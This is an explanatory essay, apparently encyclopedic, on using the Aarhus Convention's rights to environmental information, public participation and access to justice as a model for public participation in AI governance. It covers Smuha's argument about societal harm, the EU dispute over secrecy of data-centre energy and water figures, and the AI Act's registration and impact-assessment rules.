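# The Aarhus Convention as a Model for Public Participation in AI Governance

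## The convention and the case for copying it

The Aarhus Convention is an international treaty that gives members of the public the right to obtain environmental information that public authorities hold, to take part in certain environmental decisions, and to go to court when an authority denies them either of these or breaks environmental law. Governments adopted it in the Danish city of Aarhus in 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, proposed that the European Union create similar rights for artificial intelligence (AI). Smuha argued that AI, like pollution, can harm a whole society without giving any one person a good reason to sue. Few other authors have made the comparison.

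### Origin and membership

The three rights go back to the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of 27 principles that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. Principle 10 begins, "Environmental issues are best handled with the participation of all concerned citizens". It then calls for access to information, an opportunity to take part in decisions, and effective access to courts and administrative proceedings. According to UNECE's *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), a guide to applying the treaty, this was the first clear global statement of the three ideas together.

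Europe had already tried parts of the idea. A 1985 European directive required an impact assessment (a study of likely effects) before authorities approved certain large projects, and a 1990 directive opened environmental information to the public. Both influenced the states that negotiated the convention. In 1995 environment ministers meeting in Sofia endorsed non-binding guidelines, and formal talks on a treaty began the following year. Environmental organisations formed a coalition to take part in the ten negotiating sessions, and UNECE calls the extent of their participation unprecedented. The convention entered into force on 30 October 2001, nine years after Rio.

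According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the convention now binds 48 Parties: 47 states and the European Union. The European Commission confirms that all 27 EU member states are among them. Belarus withdrew in 2022, Guinea-Bissau joined in 2023 and Uzbekistan joined in 2025. Any member of the United Nations may apply to join, but Guinea-Bissau is so far the only Party from outside the UNECE region. The United States, Canada and Russia belong to UNECE but have never joined the convention. Even extending the treaty itself to AI would therefore not bind the United States, where several of the largest AI developers operate.

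### Rights against one's own government

Unlike most environmental treaties, which set out what states owe each other, the Aarhus Convention sets out what each state owes to the public, including its own citizens. It sets no pollution limits and does not determine whether an authority should approve a given factory or road. An authority may license a polluting plant and still comply if it released the information it held, heard the public, obeyed its own environmental law and left the decision open to challenge.

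Article 1 of the convention presents the three procedural rights as helping to protect every person's right to live in an environment adequate to their health and well-being. When the United Kingdom ratified the convention in 2005, it declared that it understood this wider right as an aspiration, and that the only legal rights it undertook to guarantee were the procedural ones.

Lawyers call the three groups of rights pillars. Under the information pillar, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information, and authorities must also collect and publish it without waiting for a request. The participation pillar lets the public take part in decisions on specific activities, in the making of environmental plans and policies, and in the drafting of binding rules. The justice pillar lets people ask a court or another independent body to review a refusal of information, a defective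 participation procedure or a breach of environmental law. Each pillar depends on the others, since people can say little about a project without information, and an authority may ignore what they say if no court can correct its decisions. Members of the public may also complain to a Compliance Committee of independent experts about a Party to the Convention.

Three definitions determine who owes these duties and who can claim them. A "public authority" is a government body at any level, or a person or body that performs government functions. The term includes the institutions of the European Union and excludes bodies acting as courts or legislatures. "The public" means any person, including a company or other legal person, and any association or group that national law or practice recognises. "The public concerned" is the narrower group of those whom an environmental decision affects or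 is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet the requirements of national law belong to this group automatically, so they do not have to show that a quarry or an incinerator, for example, will harm them.

Under the convention's definition of a public authority, a private company has obligations only if it performs government functions. A literal copy for AI would therefore apply to a city council that buys an algorithm for sorting welfare claims, but not to a private company's decision to release a new model.

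The model has already spread to one other region. Latin American and Caribbean states adopted a treaty on the same three rights in Escazú, Costa Rica, on 4 March 2018. The United Nations' record of the *Regional Agreement on Access to Information, Public Participation and Justice* (the Escazú Agreement) lists its entry into force as 22 April 2021 and, as of April 2025, 24 signatories and 17 Parties. The agreement is good evidence that the three rights can work in other legal systems, but little evidence that they can be applied to another subject, because it also deals with the environment. The closest test of that is the Aarhus Convention's treatment of genetically modified organisms. Under its text, Parties are to involve the public in decisions to release such organisms "to the extent feasible and appropriate", and the Parties added guidelines in 2002 and adopted an amendment in 2005.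 Even there, the reason for involving the public was that the organisms would enter the environment.

### Why society needs its own remedy

Smuha starts her argument for going further by defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which covers the breach of a right as well as physical injury. She then asks whose interest is set back.

Her main example is a biased facial recognition system. If it leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such injuries to people of colour, even if they have never met. Societal harm is damage to the interest everyone has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including white people and people the system has never scanned. In Smuha's other two examples, targeted political manipulation damages democracy as well as the voters it deceives, and AI advice to officials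 on welfare, tax fraud or the risk of reoffending can weaken the rule of law if the official who signs the decision cannot judge whether the advice was sound.

Most of the people who share this interest have no claim that a court will hear. This is true even if, as a sceptic could reply, an interest that everyone holds is only a very large sum of individual interests.

When Smuha wrote in 2021, EU law relied heavily on people who could show a breach of their own rights to challenge harmful AI. She gives three reasons why this fails. The first is the knowledge gap problem. People seldom learn that a system has harmed them, because they see neither how it works nor where it is used, and those who suspect harm have trouble proving the cause. The second is the threshold problem. A person may know about the harm but reasonably decide that it is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, even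 though the damage to society is large. The third is the egocentrism problem. Someone who consents to share personal data in return for a service may give up the right to complain, while the effects fall on people who never consented, since a company can use what it learned from one person to target another.

European data protection law partly overcomes these obstacles. It allows certain organisations to complain on a person's behalf, and member states may also let them act on their own initiative. However, the organisation must still show that somebody's data rights were breached, so secrecy and consent remain obstacles. Smuha also acknowledges that individual human rights have sometimes greatly benefited society at large. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on them to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. She does not think this route is dependable,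 because courts typically still require proof of individual harm.

### The likeness to pollution

Environmental lawyers faced the same difficulties earlier. Pollution may do its damage years after it is discharged, and discharges that are almost harmless individually may be harmful in the thousands. The person living next to the source may not know or care about it, while the harm reaches another country or a later generation.

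Smuha finds the same delay and accumulation in AI, where one manipulated voter does not spoil an election and one badly reasoned welfare decision does not undo the rule of law. Responsibility is also spread among many contributors, which philosophers call the problem of many hands and have studied in the case of climate change. She sees this problem in AI at three levels: among the makers of a system's components, among the staff of an organisation that uses the system, and across the network of other organisations that use it, where there may be no single cause.

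Legislators responded to pollution by recognising a clean environment as an interest of society, and by no longer leaving its defence to injured individuals alone. From the law that followed, Smuha takes three kinds of mechanism:

- Public oversight: authorities enforce binding standards, and whoever plans to use an AI system that could damage a societal interest first publishes an impact assessment. For systems with considerable effects, the public can comment on it.
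- Public monitoring: an agency gathers and publishes independent information on what AI is doing to interests such as equality and the rule of law, much as the European Environment Agency does for air and water.
- Procedural rights: members of the public can obtain information about the AI systems that authorities use, comment on plans to adopt them, and challenge the resulting decisions, all without proving harm to themselves.

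Smuha takes only the procedural rights from the Aarhus Convention. She models oversight on EU legislation on impact assessment and technical standards, and monitoring on an EU agency. She addresses EU policymakers throughout, and wants the EU to apply the convention's reasoning in its own laws, though not necessarily through a single AI statute. She does not call for a new treaty or an amendment to the convention, and her proposals include no counterpart to its Compliance Committee.

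She suggests going beyond the convention in one respect, by exploring whether the same rights should apply to private companies whose systems shape public life, especially social media platforms, while protecting business secrets. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, a few months before her article appeared. Smuha welcomed the draft's system of public supervision but found the draft "entirely silent" on procedural rights for society. The draft changed before the EU adopted it in 2024.

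### Where the analogy is weak

Smuha acknowledges that the parallel has limits. Unlike an oil spill, damage to the rule of law is not visible or easy to measure, which makes it hard to set a standard that an inspector could verify or to track a trend over time. She proposes breaking abstract interests into parts, as the World Justice Project, a research organisation, does in its Rule of Law Index. This helps only partly, because an index that scores whole countries can show a decline without showing how much any one algorithm contributed to it.

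The measurement problem affects some of Smuha's proposals more than others. A monitoring agency can do little without metrics, but a right to read a document or comment on a plan doesn't depend on them. Such a right does need a clear scope, so that officials know when it applies. The Aarhus Convention provides one in an annex that lists activities presumed to have a significant effect on the environment. Smuha concedes that EU law does not define a societal interest, and points to the values in the EU's founding treaty, including dignity, democracy, equality and the rule of law. Those values are broad enough to cover almost any government use of AI, so someone would still have to write a list of covered uses, and that list would probably be the most contested part of the law.

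She adds that the interests at stake are too diverse for a single remedy. Because AI is often only one cause among several, she says, a rule covering every technology may sometimes work better than a rule for AI. The EU would also need a legal basis for acting, and its member states do not always interpret their shared values the same way. She does not claim that the analogy always holds or that the environmental mechanisms are infallible. But her article does not analyze how those mechanisms fall short, which is a considerable gap in an argument for borrowing them.

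### Other proposals

Few proposals name the convention as a model for AI, and Smuha's is the most developed. Several other works come close to the idea from different starting points.

Some papers concern the environment itself. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) invokes Principle 10 to demand that local communities receive clear information about AI infrastructure and a say in decisions about it. It also asks for an environmental impact assessment of every project. These demands apply environmental principles to AI's use of energy, water and materials, which the convention can already cover wherever an AI facility affects its surroundings. *Dawn of a new information frontier* (Whittaker and Weaver, 2025) instead examines what AI means for the existing right to environmental information.

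A larger body of writing calls for public participation in AI in general terms. *The Right to AI* (2025) treats AI as a collective resource and argues that the public should help set its objectives and decide which risks are acceptable, through local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) lists precedents from India and abroad, including an environmental treaty, the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources. Under the protocol, anyone who wants to use the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities needs their prior informed consent and must share the benefits with them. Consent is a stronger power than any in the Aarhus Convention, which requires an authority to take comments into account but lets it make the decision. But the power to consent belongs to identifiable communities with something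 to withhold, and societal harm is hard to address because there is no such community.

Unlike most calls for participation, the Aarhus model gives people whom the authorities leave out a way to challenge their exclusion. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, shows why this matters. The state has placed duties on its agencies, but those duties can exist without giving residents any right they can invoke. An agency may meet every internal requirement while the person affected never learns that it used AI, which is Smuha's knowledge gap in practice. The one remedy the state has enacted covers intentional harm to a named victim, so it does not fit the ordinary failures of a government's own systems. Colorado's replacement AI law goes somewhat further by giving consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Smuha's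 proposal would allow court challenges by the person the system judged and also by a neighbour it did not affect.

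## Access to information

Article 4 of the convention covers requests for environmental information, and Article 5 covers publishing it without a request. Both articles already matter for AI because data centres use large amounts of electricity and water. In September 2026, a dispute over the secrecy of data centres' electricity and water figures reached the Compliance Committee.

### How a request works

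Any person or organisation, whatever their nationality or place of residence, can request information from any authority that holds it, even if another body produced it. They do not have to give a reason. Requiring applicants to prove an interest would block the people who most need the information, such as someone who suspects that a factory is polluting a river but cannot yet show how it affects them.

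In a review for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of 190 environmental organisations, Hafen (2025) describes the Convention's definition of environmental information as notably broad. It covers the state of air, water, soil and wildlife, as well as the energy, noise, radiation, policies and laws likely to affect them.

The authority has one month to answer, or two if the request is large or complex. EU institutions have 15 working days, which they may double. In a Spanish case, the Compliance Committee held that an authority cannot use repeated extensions to go past two months. In a Ukrainian case, it held that the volume of the material does not justify a refusal, although the authority may charge for supplying it.

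An authority may refuse a request if it does not hold the information, if the request is manifestly unreasonable or too general, or if the material is unfinished. It may also refuse if disclosure would harm certain interests, including public security, court proceedings, commercial confidentiality, intellectual property and personal data. A less familiar ground protects those who supplied information when no law obliged them, or could have obliged them, to do so.

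Even where one of these interests is at stake, the authority must read the exception narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. If it can separate the sensitive part, it must release the rest. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by London barristers, cites a Compliance Committee case under which the authority must disclose information when the harm is fairly small and the public interest is significant. If the authority refuses a request, it must give reasons and explain how to seek review by a court or another independent body.

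Companies have a weaker claim to secrecy when the information concerns emissions. A chemical firm might object that competitors could work out its output from its discharge figures. The convention protects this kind of legitimate economic interest, but still requires disclosure of emissions information that is relevant to protecting the environment. The EU's rules for its own institutions are firmer. According to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*, the public interest in emissions information overrides commercial interests, so the two are not weighed against each other.

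Much therefore depends on what counts as an emission. In the 2016 Bayer CropScience case, the EU Court of Justice held that the term includes the foreseeable release of a pesticide in normal use, not only discharges from industrial plants. The court also held that information does not count as information on emissions merely because it has some link to them.

### Publication and pollutant registers

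Under Article 5, authorities must collect environmental information, keep it up to date and make it available in public databases. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, they must immediately release any information that could help people protect themselves. Hafen considers the routine duties loose and non-specific. Companies have even fewer obligations, since governments need only encourage businesses with a significant environmental impact to inform the public about that impact.

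A protocol to the convention, adopted in Kyiv in 2003, addresses this weakness by requiring each state that joins to set up a pollutant release and transfer register. Every year, industrial sites above certain thresholds report to the state how much of each listed pollutant they released into air, water and land, and how much they sent elsewhere in waste. The state then publishes the figures for each site. If it keeps something confidential, the state must say in the register what type of information is missing and why.

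Article 4 gives people a right to request documents from the state, but this right is of little use if only the company has them. The protocol solves this problem by requiring companies to report the information to the state.

### How well the rules work

The EU's version of the register, the Industrial Emissions Portal, covers around 60,000 installations. Hafen reports that these installations account for roughly 20% of Europe's emissions of air and water pollutants and about 40% of the EU's industrial greenhouse gases. Industrial air pollution cost society between €2.7 trillion and €4.3 trillion from 2012 to 2021, according to European Environment Agency data he cites.

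Yet Hafen finds the portal hard to use for judging a factory. It does not integrate permit conditions or inspection findings, and it lacks figures on each site's energy, water and chemical use. It gives releases in tonnes per year, while the EU's pollution standards use concentrations, so a reader cannot compare a plant's releases with the standards. It also refers to an exception for confidential business information without specifying what the exception covers. A better design is possible. Norway's register plots each plant's emissions against its permit limit and includes the full inspection reports.

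National portals vary too. Slovenia spreads environmental impact assessments over three websites, while Ireland has a single convenient one with incomplete data. Hafen says that delays in answering information requests are common at every level of government, and that bulldozers may already be at work when an answer arrives. The European Environmental Bureau campaigns for stronger rules, so it may tend to choose examples of failure, but anyone can easily check the gaps in the portal.

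EU institutions have also withheld documents that they should have released. The European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026) records a finding of maladministration against the European Commission for refusing access to documents about a proposed mine.

### The dispute over data centres

A 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre operators to report the energy and water use of sites whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The Commission receives all the figures, and each member state can see those for its own territory.

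The public sees only national and EU-wide totals for data centres, so residents can find out how much water their country's data centres use but not how much a nearby one uses. Article 5(5) of Regulation 2024/1364, which the Commission adopted in March 2024, requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. The same paragraph classifies that information in advance as commercially sensitive under the EU's access laws.

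In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026), journalists at Investigate Europe, traced the origin of this paragraph. They reported that the Commission's draft of December 2023 provided for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical new articles making the individual figures confidential. The final regulation included this text almost word for word. Landmark Chambers add that the Commission consulted many others and rejected some of the two organisations' other suggestions.

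The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is true of publication, because the December draft already provided for publishing only totals. But that provision does not by itself stop an authority from answering a request about one site. According to Schmidt and Joyner, the text that prevents such answers came from the lobbyists.

Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons for the change. It argued that competitors could use electricity and traffic figures to see where demand was growing, and that attackers could use a site's bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it. The Commission relied only on the commercial argument. In the regulation's preamble, it notes that the parent directive forbids publishing legally protected trade secrets, and concludes that the reported figures must stay confidential (EUR-Lex). This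 treats every reported figure as a trade secret, which goes further than the directive does.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule could violate EU transparency law, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the Compliance Committee and could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Landmark Chambers, whose barristers have represented the United Kingdom before the committee, also considers the rule inconsistent with earlier decisions. In 2010, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-266/09 that an authority must weigh the interests separately for each request, even if a general law supplies criteria. The Compliance Committee found Slovakia in breach because its nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information secret, with no possibility of release.

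These precedents make a strong case against blanket secrecy, but they do not entitle the public to every figure. Electricity and water consumption are not obviously emissions, so an authority might still have to weigh disclosure against commercial interests. Waste heat is closer to being an emission. A lawful system could keep a site's bandwidth secret while releasing its annual water use.

According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission also worried that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But keeping the figures secret has not produced good reporting. Only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. In the Netherlands, the official list included 104 data centres, while the industry association counted 186 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy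 usage secret*).

Political pressure grew in May, when 35 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to delete the paragraph (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They also objected to an email in which a senior Commission official had told national authorities that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for each site. A week later, the head of the European Environment Agency said that the EU must make technology companies disclose the footprint of their data centres (Weise, 2026, *Don’t let Big Tech hide ecological cost of AI*).

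The Commission offered a public label instead. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, reports that each site will receive grades from A to G, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A ratio of 1.15 or less earns an A, and a ratio above 1.90 earns a G. Because the measure is a ratio, a huge data centre can get the same grade as a small one while using many times as much electricity. The label helps customers compare suppliers, but a town can learn little from it about the load on its grid.

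The European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* on 21 September 2026. According to WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), the regulation keeps the confidentiality rule, and MEPs had until 9 November to object.

Meanwhile, reporters had tried to obtain the figures directly. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, including total energy use, drinking water and waste heat. Another applicant, Papaevangelou, asked for anonymised figures for each site to address the Commission's concerns about commercial confidentiality.

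At the end of September Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, complained to the Compliance Committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission's secrecy breaches all three pillars, because people cannot participate in decisions or hold officials to account without the figures. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the committee would rule in November on whether the complaint was admissible. It also gave the Commission's totals for 2025, which rest on incomplete data: 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water.

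### Information about AI systems

The convention covers a data centre's water use but not the behaviour of the models it runs. Smuha's proposed right to information about the AI systems that public authorities use, including those they buy from private companies, would fill part of this gap.

The closest parallel in EU law is the AI Act's public database, which resembles Article 5 of the Convention more than Article 4. It covers "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as education, employment and welfare. The company that supplies such a system must enter its purpose and a short description of its data and logic. Public authorities, unlike private users, must also register their use of the system and summarise their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

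The exceptions cover some of the most sensitive uses. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A supplier that decides its system poses no significant risk, despite falling in a listed area, must still register it, which lets outsiders question that judgement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but the amendments that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 kept it. The same amendments postponed the rules for the listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, so it is too early to judge how useful the database is.

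The AI Act also does not give the general public a right to request more than the database contains. It entitles people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system to an explanation of those decisions. Everyone else must rely on ordinary freedom of information law.

A Spanish case shows that such laws can require a government to release source code. BOSCO is a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, found that it was turning away eligible people and asked for the source code. The government refused, and lower courts upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that neither ground justified the refusal and ordered the state to hand over the code. It reasoned that outside scrutiny can help make a program safer by finding its weaknesses.

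The court applied Spain's general transparency law, not the Aarhus Convention, but the result is close to what Smuha wants, because an organisation obtained information about a public system without having been harmed by it. But BOSCO was an easier case than most AI systems would be. The state owned the program, and its code contained fixed rules that a programmer could compare with the legislation. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends largely on numerical parameters learned from data, so the code alone would reveal much less. A useful request would also have to cover test results, error rates and the instructions given to staff.

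The EU Court of Justice's Public.Resource.Org judgment of March 2024 may also help people who want to scrutinise AI. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four technical standards on toy safety, which standards bodies normally sell. The court ordered disclosure because such standards form part of EU law, and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and others. Similar standards are to spell out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The applicants had invoked both the EU's Aarhus rules and its general regulation on access to documents, but the court based its finding of an overriding public interest on the general regulation and the rule of law. The judgment is therefore a precedent for free access to technical standards that form part of EU law, but it gives little support to extending environmental rights to AI.

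### Secrecy, measurement and security

Private developers hold most of the important information about the largest AI models, so a right to information from public authorities does not cover it. EU environmental law already covers information that a company holds on an authority's behalf. The same wording in an AI law could partly solve the problem for systems that authorities buy. Authorities could also require access to test results in their contracts.

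The pollutant registers offer a better pattern for models that no authority has bought. A law would require developers to report specified facts to a regulator, which would publish them under each developer's name. The legal requirement matters even when companies are willing to cooperate, because the convention's exception for voluntary suppliers would let an authority withhold what a developer had chosen to share, unless the law could have required the developer to share it.

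Existing AI laws require developers to report information to regulators but require little of it to be published. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, while most of their technical documentation goes to the Commission only on request and under confidentiality rules. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but exempts the reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised summaries instead. Regulators may learn a good deal from these rules, but the public could be left with totals that cannot be traced to any company, as it is with data centres.

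Trade secret claims are harder to overcome for AI because AI has no equivalent of a measured emission. A tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same substance whichever factory releases it, but an "error" in a welfare system may have nothing in common with an "error" in a chatbot. Without such a clear category, a company can describe almost anything about its model as commercially sensitive, and an official must weigh each claim.

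Legislators could respond by listing the information that commercial secrecy never justifies withholding about a system a public authority uses: its purpose, its error rates for different groups, the number of its decisions that officials later reversed, and reports of serious incidents. Each item can be counted or described within one type of use, although no single unit covers them all. The list would be less precise than a pollutant register, and companies would dispute what it covers, but the EU portal, with its mismatched units, shows that a register can be useful even if its data are not fully comparable. The dispute over data centre labels shows that the choice of measure matters, because a ratio can be accurate and still leave out the number people need.

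Security is the most serious objection to disclosure. Publishing a model's parameters would let anyone copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody could reverse the release. Details of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker, and fraudsters could use the exact thresholds of a fraud detection system to avoid being caught. The reasoning in BOSCO does not resolve these cases, because outside scrutiny improves a system only if its owner can fix the problems others find.

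The convention allows authorities to refuse requests for information on grounds of public security, and an AI law could do the same. It does not allow them to withhold whole categories of information without examining the contents, and the Slovak decision applied this rule even to a nuclear regulator. Under an AI law, an authority could withhold a model's parameters and attack methods while releasing its purpose, test scores and incident history. It could delay publishing a flaw until the developer had repaired it, and let independent auditors see material too dangerous to publish. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real risk from an excuse, and they would often depend on the developer for the evidence.

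## Public participation in decisions

Three articles of the convention give the public a chance to influence decisions, and the authority's duties become weaker as the decisions become more general. Article 6 sets out a detailed procedure for permits. Article 7 applies parts of that procedure to plans and programmes. Article 8, on regulations and other binding rules, requires a Party only to "strive to promote" effective participation.

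### Permits, plans and rules

Article 6 applies to activities listed in the convention's first annex, including refineries, steelworks, nuclear power stations and combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. It also covers unlisted activities that may significantly affect the environment, and each Party must determine which ones do. A Party may exempt national defence projects case by case.

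Early in the procedure, the authority must tell the public concerned what the applicant wants to do, which decisions are possible, who will decide and how to comment. It must also give them free access to the file, which must include the expected emissions, the significant effects, the measures planned to reduce them, the main alternatives the applicant studied and a non-technical summary. Any member of the public may then comment, in writing or at a hearing. The authority must hold this consultation "when all options are open", take due account of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons.

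The public has no veto, but the authority must explain its decision publicly. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) cites a Lithuanian case in which the committee held that private replies to each commenter were not enough.

An authority may need to hold a new round of public participation when it reconsiders or updates a permit's conditions. The committee asks whether the review could significantly change the activity's basic parameters, or will address significant environmental aspects that the original permit did not cover. Participation can be required even if the authority ends up changing nothing, or if the change would benefit the environment. Under this approach, the Netherlands needed to involve the public before extending a nuclear plant's life from 40 to 60 years.

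Article 7 covers any plan or programme "relating to the environment", even one without significant effects. The authority must supply the necessary information, allow reasonable time, consult while options are open and take due account of the result. For broader policies, a Party need only endeavour to provide opportunities to participate, to the extent appropriate. According to Schneider and Andrusevych, the committee found that two weeks was too short for public participation on Ireland's renewable energy plan. In a Dutch case, the national government agreed on a higher target with the provinces before consulting the public, which left no realistic option of rejecting it.

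### The Withdrawal Bill finding

The committee's finding on the United Kingdom's EU Withdrawal Bill shows that even Article 8 contains firm requirements. The bill, which the government drafted after the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, freed British courts from following the EU Court of Justice and gave ministers broad powers to amend the EU laws that Britain kept. About 80% of British environmental law came from the EU at the time of the referendum, according to *UN committee finds UK breached Aarhus rights* (2025) by the environmental organisation Friends of the Earth. Yet the government sent the bill to Parliament without first publishing a draft for comment, and Friends of the Earth complained to the committee in 2017.

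The government argued that Article 8 covers only secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers Parliament has given them. It also relied on the convention's exemption for bodies acting in a legislative capacity. Landmark Chambers' *Brexit is back!*, an analysis of the draft findings, explains that the committee rejected both arguments because a ministry that drafts a bill is still a public authority, and the exemption begins only when parliament starts to deliberate on the text.

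The committee also held that, despite the word "strive", Article 8 sets four minimum requirements. The authority must allow enough time, publish the draft, let the public comment on it directly or through representative bodies, and take the result into account as far as possible. The United Kingdom had met none of them. The referendum did not count as participation, because voters had answered a question about EU membership without seeing a draft law. A government white paper that invited feedback did not count either, because it contained no draft provisions.

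The committee found a further breach because the country had no consistent framework for such consultations, only non-binding guidance. It recommended that the government create such a framework for all draft legislation that may significantly affect the environment. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that in November 2025 the Meeting of the Parties postponed deciding whether to endorse the finding.

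An AI law with a rule like Article 8 would give people a say on a ministry's draft but not on what legislators add later. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots. The European Parliament and the member states added these rules during the legislative process, so a rule like Article 8 would not have given the public a say on them.

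### Participation in practice

Even where the duties are clear, authorities often consult too late. In a review for the European Environmental Bureau, Silk and Martins (2025) examined how EU member states updated their national energy and climate plans in 2023 and 2024. The European Commission told 25 of the 27 states to improve public participation. Germany, Greece, Ireland and Sweden held their first consultation after submitting their draft plans, and nine countries allowed a month or less for replies. At least four did not clearly explain how comments had affected the final plan. Lithuania did better, holding working group meetings open to everyone and proposing around 600 new measures based on public input.

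Public participation in permit decisions has similar problems. In 2023 Portugal's environment agency gave the public ten working days to read more than 7,000 pages about a proposed lithium mine at Covas do Barroso. After protests it extended the period to 24 days. It received 912 submissions, of which 909 opposed the mine, and then gave the project conditional approval. Silk and Martins call this "citizenwashing", which means appearing to involve the public without taking its views into account.

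The original deadline is stronger evidence for their point than the number of objections, since nobody can assess 700 pages a day. The number of objections does not prove it, because opponents of a mine are more likely to write in than people who do not mind it, and the convention does not require authorities to count votes.

### Data centre permits

Article 6 already applies to some of the infrastructure behind AI. Its annex does not mention data centres, but their backup generators can exceed the 50-megawatt threshold for combustion plants. *Faster approval procedures for data centres?*, a February 2026 analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that a data centre in Germany does not itself need an environmental impact assessment. Its generators need a preliminary assessment from 50 megawatts of thermal output and a full one from 200. Residents may therefore be consulted about emergency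 generators when their main concern is the site's everyday use of water and electricity. They also cannot compare the proposed site's use with that of existing sites, because the EU keeps those figures confidential.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, and named data centres as a strategic sector. Authorities would have 30 days to decide what a developer's report must cover, and public participation would last no longer than 30 to 90 days, with extensions for complex projects. Ninety days could be enough for a well-organised consultation. The provision on changes to existing projects is more doubtful. It would require a new assessment only if the changes involve extensive work with risks similar to or greater than those of the project itself. The Compliance Committee's test is broader because it covers changes to a project's basic parameters,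 even if they add less risk than the original project.

### A worked example: scoring welfare claimants

The same procedure can be adapted to a government's use of AI. Suppose that a city's welfare agency plans to buy a system that gives each claimant a fraud score, so that investigators know which files to check first. Under an AI law modelled on Article 6, the purchase could go as follows:

1. The agency checks whether the law applies. An annex lists systems that influence who receives, keeps or must repay a benefit, so the agency cannot avoid the procedure by calling the score mere advice.
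2. Before inviting bids, it announces the plan on its website, in letters to claimants and through welfare advice groups. The notice names the official who will decide and gives the deadline for comments.
3. It opens the file free of charge. The file describes the system's purpose, the data it would use, the highest error rates the agency would accept for different groups, and alternatives such as random checks or more caseworkers.
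4. The public has six weeks to comment. A disability organisation warns that people with fluctuating health often report changes in income, which the system could mistake for fraud. A taxpayers' group objects that random checks would miss organised fraud.
5. The agency decides to buy the system but excludes the number of reported income changes from the data. It publishes its reasons, including why it rejected random checks.
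6. Two years later, it wants to suspend payments automatically when a score is high. This changes the system's basic function, so the agency consults again. It would not need to do so to fix a software fault.

The main difficulty is timing. All options are open only before the agency chooses a supplier, but the agency cannot publish a product's actual error rates until it has tested that product. It would probably need a second, shorter consultation before signing the contract.

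The public impact assessment that Smuha proposes would also come early, before an administration designs or buys a system. If the administration went ahead, the system would have to meet standards on matters such as accuracy and bias. Independent auditors could examine it, and at least the outcome of their audits would be public. These later checks matter because a system's performance can change as the population or the data change.

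### The AI Act's impact assessment

The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for most high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause, how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong.

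They then notify a market surveillance authority of the results, but do not need its approval. The public sees only the summaries that public authorities enter in the act's database. The act's preamble suggests involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but no article requires it. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that most users seek the views of affected groups' representatives and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out. The 2026 amendments postponed the assessment duty to December 2027 as well.

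The assessment also comes later than in Smuha's proposal. The act requires it before first use, so the welfare agency could sign a contract before considering the risks. By then, cancelling the purchase would cost money and embarrass the officials who had approved it. Consulting the public that late would repeat the mistake of the countries that asked for comments after submitting their energy plans. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI (the AI Convention) does not fill this gap, because its only provision on public consultation is a general article.

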